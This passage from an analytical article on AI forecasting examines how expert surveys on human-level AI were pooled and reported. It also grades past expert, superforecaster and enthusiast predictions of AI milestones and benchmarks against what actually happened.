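Taking the median of the experts' probabilities for each year gives the same curve as taking the median of their years for each probability. If at least half of the experts see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, then at least half have their 50% year in 2060 or earlier. This is the only reason Adamczewski gives for preferring the median. He rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option.

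Using the median instead of the mean has little effect on the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL taken separately, but it changes the rest of the curve. For each of the six milestones that Adamczewski plots, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. In the early years, most people give low probabilities and a few enthusiasts pull the mean up. In the later years, most people are nearly certain and a few sceptics pull the mean down. The median gives both minorities less influence, so the same answers produce a steeper curve that suggests more certainty.

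The median can also be unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it did over FAOL. Suppose 51 of 100 experts give a 5% chance by 2090 and the other 49 give 95%. The median is 5% and the mean about 49%. If two experts switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to about 51%. The mean is a much better indication that about half the experts expect the event and half don't.

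### One headline or two

Adamczewski's preferred version pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL as if they all answered one question about full automation. The table shows the years in which the curves from this version and the original method reach a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Question | Curve | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks) | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
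| FAOL (occupations) | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row uses the same type of curve, loss function and averaging as the original analysis, but it reaches 50% in 2110 instead of the published 2116. Adamczewski reports both years without explaining the difference. A likely cause is a small difference in how the old and new programs clean the data or search for the best curve. He wrote the new code from scratch because the old analysis consisted of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

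Such a difference would shift the 50% year more on the FAOL curve because that curve rises slowly. It takes 59 years to go from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%, so near 50% it probably rises by no more than about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a six-year gap reflects a difference in probability of at most about three percentage points. The HLMI curve rises much faster towards 50%, which both programs place in 2047. It would be a mistake to read the change from 2116 to 2110 as a correction of the experts' forecast.

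The combined row differs from the other two in several ways. Adamczewski's combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the curve for either question alone. Combining the questions can't explain this. In 2110, the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve at 50%, so an equal-weight average would be at 65% and would not reach 80% until later. The earlier date must come from median pooling, because the flexible curves make little difference.

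The 50% year of 2073 comes mainly from combining the two questions, since pooling hardly changes the middle of either curve. It also depends on how much weight each question gets. Adamczewski weights them equally by resampling the FAOL answers (774, against 1,714 for HLMI), so each FAOL respondent counts about 2.2 times as much as each HLMI respondent. If he had counted every respondent once, HLMI would have made up 69% of the pool, and the combined date would have been earlier.

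His main argument for combining is that people will repeat a single year whatever the authors do, and that publishing two years lets them choose the one they like. To see which they choose, he checked 20 articles that cited the survey's preprint, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If the six had been equally likely to give either date, the chance of all six giving the HLMI date would have been 1 in 64.

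The sample is small, and the pattern doesn't prove that the writers chose the more exciting number. They may have used HLMI because it comes first in the paper's abstract and is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. The omission has continued. In their key findings on AGI timelines, Sarma and colleagues give the 2047 date and its 13-year shift since the previous survey, but no date for occupations. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *when do experts think human level ai will be created* objected to the same omission. The post said human-level AI would probably arrive in its readers' lifetimes, and the reader pointed out that most of them won't be alive in 2116, the date for occupations.

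Adamczewski also argues from consistency. Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although these differ by a factor of two for HLMI. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why answers about two descriptions of nearly the same event should always be kept separate.

The argument against combining the results is that nobody knows why the two descriptions produce such different dates. The combined year is not a forecast of anything if respondents understood FAOL as a different event, and even if they understood it as the same event, it has the same weakness as a compromise between the two question formats. A reader who sees only 2073 also can't tell that the question's wording shifts the date by more than sixty years, which is perhaps the most important thing to know about this forecast. Adamczewski rates his confidence in combining as "moderate"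 and wants the separate results to remain available. The combined curve is a fairer single headline than 2047 alone, but giving both dates takes only a few more words and tells the reader more.

AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its own website. Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's authors, recommended the report in a December 2024 AI Impacts blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and credited it with "several improvements". AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published a rebuttal. Anyone can use Adamczewski's open code, *espai* (under the username tadamcz), to try other combinations of curve, loss function and pooling method. Adamczewski reported that AI Impacts planned to use the code for later waves of the survey.

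The published headlines still keep their old form. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, which came out ten months after that blog post, averages gamma curves and reports HLMI and FAOL separately. The 2024 wave also has separate dates for the two questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the newest HLMI date in a series with the old figure for 2023, so the new date presumably comes from the same averaging method. Keeping one method ensures that a change between waves doesn't come from a change in the statistics.

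### The disagreement behind the curve

Adamczewski is most confident that every chart should show how widely the experts' individual curves differ, instead of the usual confidence interval around their average. This change wouldn't affect the headline year. In his combined analysis, the pooled chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

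Even that range leaves out half of the experts. Adamczewski chose the middle 50% because it was the widest band that was still informative. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Some of the spread comes from the survey itself. The combined data mix two questions and two formats, and people with identical beliefs could give very different answers depending on which question and format they saw. Analysts could separate this effect from real disagreement by showing the range within each of the four versions. The raw answers suggest that most of the spread would remain. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, all answering the same question in the same format, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

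For 2103, the middle half range from 25% to 100%. The survey didn't ask anyone about that year, but a commenter on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, took the upper figure as a sign of overconfidence, since people who write 100% can hardly mean 90%. The latest date in the fixed-years format was 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for FAOL, and at most about 15% of respondents given that format put the chance of HLMI by 2063 above 95%. Respondents given the other format weren't asked about any probability above 90%.

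Most of the 100% figures must therefore come from the part of the curve beyond the respondents' last answers. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years has given no probability above 90%, but a gamma curve fitted to those answers gives about 98% by 2103. The range for 2048 is more trustworthy because that date falls within the period most respondents considered.

Adamczewski recommends that writers with room for only one sentence report a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is better than a lone 50% year because it shows the forecast's uncertainty. It still doesn't show how much experts disagree, and the choice of pooling method matters most at these two probabilities. Someone preparing for an early arrival would find a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 in the original analysis, 17 years earlier than the 20% date for full automation in the new one.

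## Forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check the surveys' forecasts for HLMI or FAOL, but many of the dates that respondents gave for smaller achievements, such as winning at poker or folding laundry, have passed.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. If p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

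Brier score = (p − o)².

The overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to an event that then happened scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 on that question. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

Forecasters need both calibration and resolution to score well, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains. Calibration means that events happen about as often as forecast, so about 5% of the events given a 5% chance happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

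A very poor score of 0.9025 on one question doesn't refute a forecast that gave the event a 5% chance, because one in 20 such events should happen. Among 20 independent events with a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. If three or more happened, which has only about an 8% chance, it would be reasonable to doubt the forecaster.

That calculation assumes that the events are independent, but AI milestones are not. One new method can bring many of them within reach at once, and a chip shortage could delay them all. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they test a forecaster's general optimism about as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions would. With 32 questions and a correlation of only 0.2, that is equivalent to between four and five independent questions.

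### Ten milestones out of 32

Levermore (2023) graded the first AI Impacts survey in February 2023, six and a half years after respondents had answered it. They had forecast when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve them within a year. Levermore allowed for that year by comparing the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what laboratories had shown publicly after six and a half.

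He judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. The experts' median answers implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, which he considers fairly good. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to be achieved sooner by the same factor (0.29). As a group, they were therefore roughly right about the overall pace.

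They were less good at telling which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the questionnaire, or up to 10% if it was lower, so a task with a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10 counts as 10%. His verdicts then give these totals:

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
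| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance (10 out of 32) would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the experts' score. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody could have known the right percentage in advance, but it shows how little the experts gained by distinguishing between tasks. Those distinctions improved their score by about 0.02, and imperfect calibration worsened it by nearly as much. The rounding doesn't explain this, since reading the probabilities off straight lines between the medians gives 0.216.

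To test whether the experts knew the order in which AI would master the tasks, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He used only one random shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. The experts did know something about the order, but only about half as much as his comparison suggests.

The score also depends on a few debatable judgements about whether milestones were met. Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the analysis, notes in its forum version that Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. One was beating the best players at the video game StarCraft. The forecast for it was 50%, so the penalty is 0.25 whether or not it was met. The whole change therefore came from the other milestone, explaining the moves of a game-playing program to a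 layman. Its forecast was 10%, so switching the verdict to "met" raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. A commenter on *scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in*, another copy of the post, had played part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves. ChatGPT then began making impossible moves, but the commenter still thought it had the skill.

### Some milestones one by one

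In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same 32 tasks and compared the 2016 forecasts with those from 2022. The table gives the years by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do each task.

| Task | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Apparently met in 2025 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
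| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 2021 | 2025 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | Disputed in 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not met by early 2023 |

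The largest error was in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human score was 90. The survey required only a performance as good as the best entrants', although a strict judge might want a result under contest conditions, since the model worked on the problems after the contest and used a lot of computing power. The 2016 respondents had given this less than a 10% chance of happening before 2031, and the 2022 respondents were off by about two years.

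The poker forecast had the right year. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of the judges Alexander relied on counted that as meeting the milestone. AI had still not won at Angry Birds when Alexander wrote, although respondents in both waves expected that to be among the first milestones met. The 2016 respondents were 90% sure it would happen by 2022.

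Whether a forecast has come true can depend on the exact wording of the question. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft players, which many people would call mastery of the game. It still did not meet the survey's conditions, which required an AI to beat the best players using a video of the screen. AlphaStar received data about the game through a special interface.

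Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not yet met the essay milestone, while Alexander judged that it had, and dated it to 2023. The essays had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and early ChatGPT essays often read well but got facts wrong. Even if AI could not quite do the task in February, it was almost certainly feasible, because a leading laboratory could have built a better essay writer within a year. A strict grader who waits for a public demonstration will tend to date milestones too late.

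Truck driving has been slower to automate than expected. In 2016 the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2026. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. But truckers also deal with city streets, bad weather and loading docks, and the survey required machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. A few highway routes don't meet that standard, so the forecast looks too early, although an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

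### Why the 2022 forecasts did worse

Alexander counted six milestones that came later than the 2016 respondents expected and six that came earlier. For the 2022 wave, he counted nine that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later.

Alexander could not have found a forecast that was too optimistic, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median in the 2022 list was 2024. The more serious finding is that the respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance each of being achieved so early. Even if they had given all 32 tasks a 10% chance, only about three should have been achieved by then.

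Some of the nine had happened before the survey, and respondents may have assumed that a question about a solved task must mean something harder. Alexander avoided this problem by looking at five milestones that, according to his judges, AI first met with ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. The median respondent had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the right answer for all five was zero years, since a laboratory was about to achieve them.

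Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right, perhaps five to ten for a moderately hard task, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. If every respondent did this, each date would have moved six years later, because the waves were six years apart. If they instead forecast calendar dates and learned nothing new, the dates wouldn't have moved. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

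That habit didn't hurt the 2016 forecasts, because tasks of middling difficulty really were five to ten years away. By 2022 many were months away or already done, and the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. The good result from 2016 was therefore partly luck. The 2022 result probably exaggerates the failure too, because most of the surprises had the same cause. Respondents who didn't foresee how good language models were about to become made one large mistake that was counted as five or more.

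### Four questions from 2018

Gruetzemacher and colleagues put four near-term questions in their 2018 survey of conference attendees to see how well the experts could forecast. They haven't published the median answers, so nobody outside the team can calculate a Brier score for the experts as a group. The outcomes still show which answers would have scored well.

Two of the questions were about self-driving cars. Level 5 automation, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, was not available by the end of 2021, so an answer of 10% would have had a squared error of 0.01 and an answer of 90% would have had a squared error of 0.81. Level 4 means driving without human backup within set limits. In late 2019 Waymo was carrying a small group of passengers around the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but no one could buy such a car. Whether level 4 was "available" by the end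 of 2019 therefore depends on whether a limited ride service counts.

Attendees in Stockholm also estimated the chance that OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. It lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the question as very near-term, which suggests it was about the August matches, but a deadline after the April match would change the outcome from no to yes. Attendees in Prague estimated the chance that deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) would be used to affect the coming American elections. There is no well-known case from the November 2018 elections, though an obscure one could satisfy the question's wording. Scoring the last question, on the quality of DeepMind's milestones, requires subjective judgment.

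An expert who gave level 5 driving a 0% chance got a perfect score of zero, even though the team's rule counts any answer of 0% or 100% as a mistake. The rule is sound advice over hundreds of questions, because being certain and wrong even once brings a full one-point penalty, but a forecaster who answers only four questions will seldom incur it.

### The tournament forecasters

The XPT's participants, who spent four months of 2022 debating their forecasts, have a longer record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, climate and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

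The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

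| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages match the figures in the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. On the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible.

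The chance of all four outcomes occurring depends on how closely they were related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If they all depended on the same advance in language models, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the range is from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The right figure for each group must lie between these extremes, since mathematical ability helps with MATH and the Olympiad but less with questions about long texts. The superforecasters' forecasts look poor even at the high end of their range, while the experts could have been unlucky.

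If every event on a list happened, whoever gave higher probabilities will look more accurate, even someone who says 90% to everything. This matters more for the Olympiad than for the three benchmarks, where it probably matters little because respondents predicted how high the scores would go and could all have guessed too high.

Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same result, a series of benchmark forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and results on the MATH benchmark fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

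Good general forecasters may do this because a standard technique in forecasting tournaments is to start from how often similar events have happened and to distrust claims that this time is different. That works well on most subjects. But when a field has just sped up, the historical rate is too slow, and the forecasters who follow it most strictly will be furthest off.

### LEAP's first results

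Few of the LEAP panel's forecasts have resolved so far. One concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming competition problems. The median forecast for the best score on its hard problems in 2026 was 14%, and AI has already reached 33%. The forecast was much too low, but the test's makers keep adding new contests, and scores on different sets of problems aren't strictly comparable because a model might score several points higher on an easier set.

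In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI would reach by the end of the year. METR, which publishes the measure, times skilled people on a range of software tasks. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months. A record can't fall, so the public's median is already too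 low, and the experts' will be too if any model improves on Mythos by about 20 minutes before the new year.

The final figure may also depend on whether METR can measure it. Mythos reached at least 16 hours on the easier standard of succeeding half the time, and METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks. METR has not published a firm figure for a stronger model since.

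### A year of progress, forecast by enthusiasts

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The respondents were far from a representative sample of experts. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and most of the 73% with some AI experience had five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest.

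| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

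Epoch AI calls the forecasts mostly accurate, with Cybench the one clear miss. OSWorld is arguably another. After Epoch AI wrote its assessment, the OSWorld result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, doubling the forecast's error.

OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. This made the task easier for anyone who answered in January, because they had much less remaining progress to predict.

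SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents were too optimistic. They may still have judged the AI's ability correctly, because faulty problems could have held the scores down. Epoch AI doubted this, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that always wrote correct code might have scored no more than 84%.

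The respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had argued that AI was unlikely to give novices real help with such weapons, and some had expected OpenAI to avoid reporting such help. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, lapsed because OpenAI dropped the category.

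Respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold from there. Tripling, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would have taken it to only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

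### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. This was true of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, Steinhardt's forecasters, and the LEAP panel. Even AI Digest's enthusiasts guessed too low more often than too high. These results aren't independent, since nearly all of them concern language models between 2021 and 2026. Forecasters might have guessed too high in a period when progress slowed.

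Levermore concludes that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 respondents expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in robotics and game-playing. By 2023, the forecast dates for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds had all passed without AI reaching those milestones. The date for truck driving has now arrived too, and no machine can do the whole job. Moving every forecast earlier would have made the forecasts for these tasks less accurate.

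There is too little evidence to say whether forecasts of economic effects have been too high or too low. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, but revenue can grow quickly without AI replacing any workers. The forecasts that matter most for work, on hours assisted by AI and the share of adults in the labor force, are mostly for 2030 and later.

The likely direction of error depends on the event being forecast. HLMI depends on the slowest kind of progress, so forecasters whose predictions were five years too late for essays and five years too early for laundry may still be too early about HLMI. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so the benchmark record is more relevant to it. That record suggests the panel's median of 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early.

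### From five years to thirty

Research on experts in other fields gives little reason to trust their long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades and found that, on average, they barely beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting software, repeats the finding that experts often forecast poorly in their own field.

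Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, conclude from past reviews that technology experts are often badly overconfident, giving ranges that too often miss the true value. In a pilot study, forecasters who were first briefed on the policy, economic and social factors around a technology gave wider ranges.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2011–2015 tournament that gave superforecasters their name showed that scoring forecasts can identify individuals and methods that clearly beat the average. But most of its questions resolved within months, and the superforecasters' skill didn't carry over to AI benchmarks. AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points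 across all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. Alexander describes the advantage on AI questions as about half the overall advantage, though it is closer to 70%.

Older predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation, partly because of a study that contained a mistake. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions. They found that the predictions strongly tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, and reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced the second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data had never separated experts from non-experts, so the study doesn't show that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

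Even after the correction, forecasters tend to predict arrival a constant number of years away, which resembles the habit Alexander sees in the 2022 milestone forecasts. In the HLMI forecasts, though, the expected wait has shrunk with each wave, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Respondents were at least reacting to something, though their forecasts could still be wrong.

Levermore thinks the 2016 results should make people slightly more willing to trust the same experts' longer-range forecasts, and less willing to trust estimates of the time remaining that are more than 1.5 times shorter or longer than the experts' own. For HLMI, that would mean a range from about 2046 to 2083. However, the inference from tasks to HLMI is weak. He tested the factor of 1.5 on tasks over five and a half years, where errors in both directions could cancel out, which can't happen with a single event like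 HLMI. Respondents' answers about HLMI also change by decades with the wording of the question. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over many.

Two results on that question conflict. In the XPT, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but their benchmark forecasts were less accurate, which is some evidence against their later date. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Checking next year's scores can't settle that disagreement.

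A better test of the surveys is now possible. The median answers from 2016 gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. If graders allow an extra year for feasibility, as Levermore did, they could judge all 28 by the summer of 2027, whereas he could judge only eight. He also had to leave out the fixed-years format, whose first date is ten years. Graders could include it and test for the first time whether asking for probabilities or years produces more accurate forecasts.
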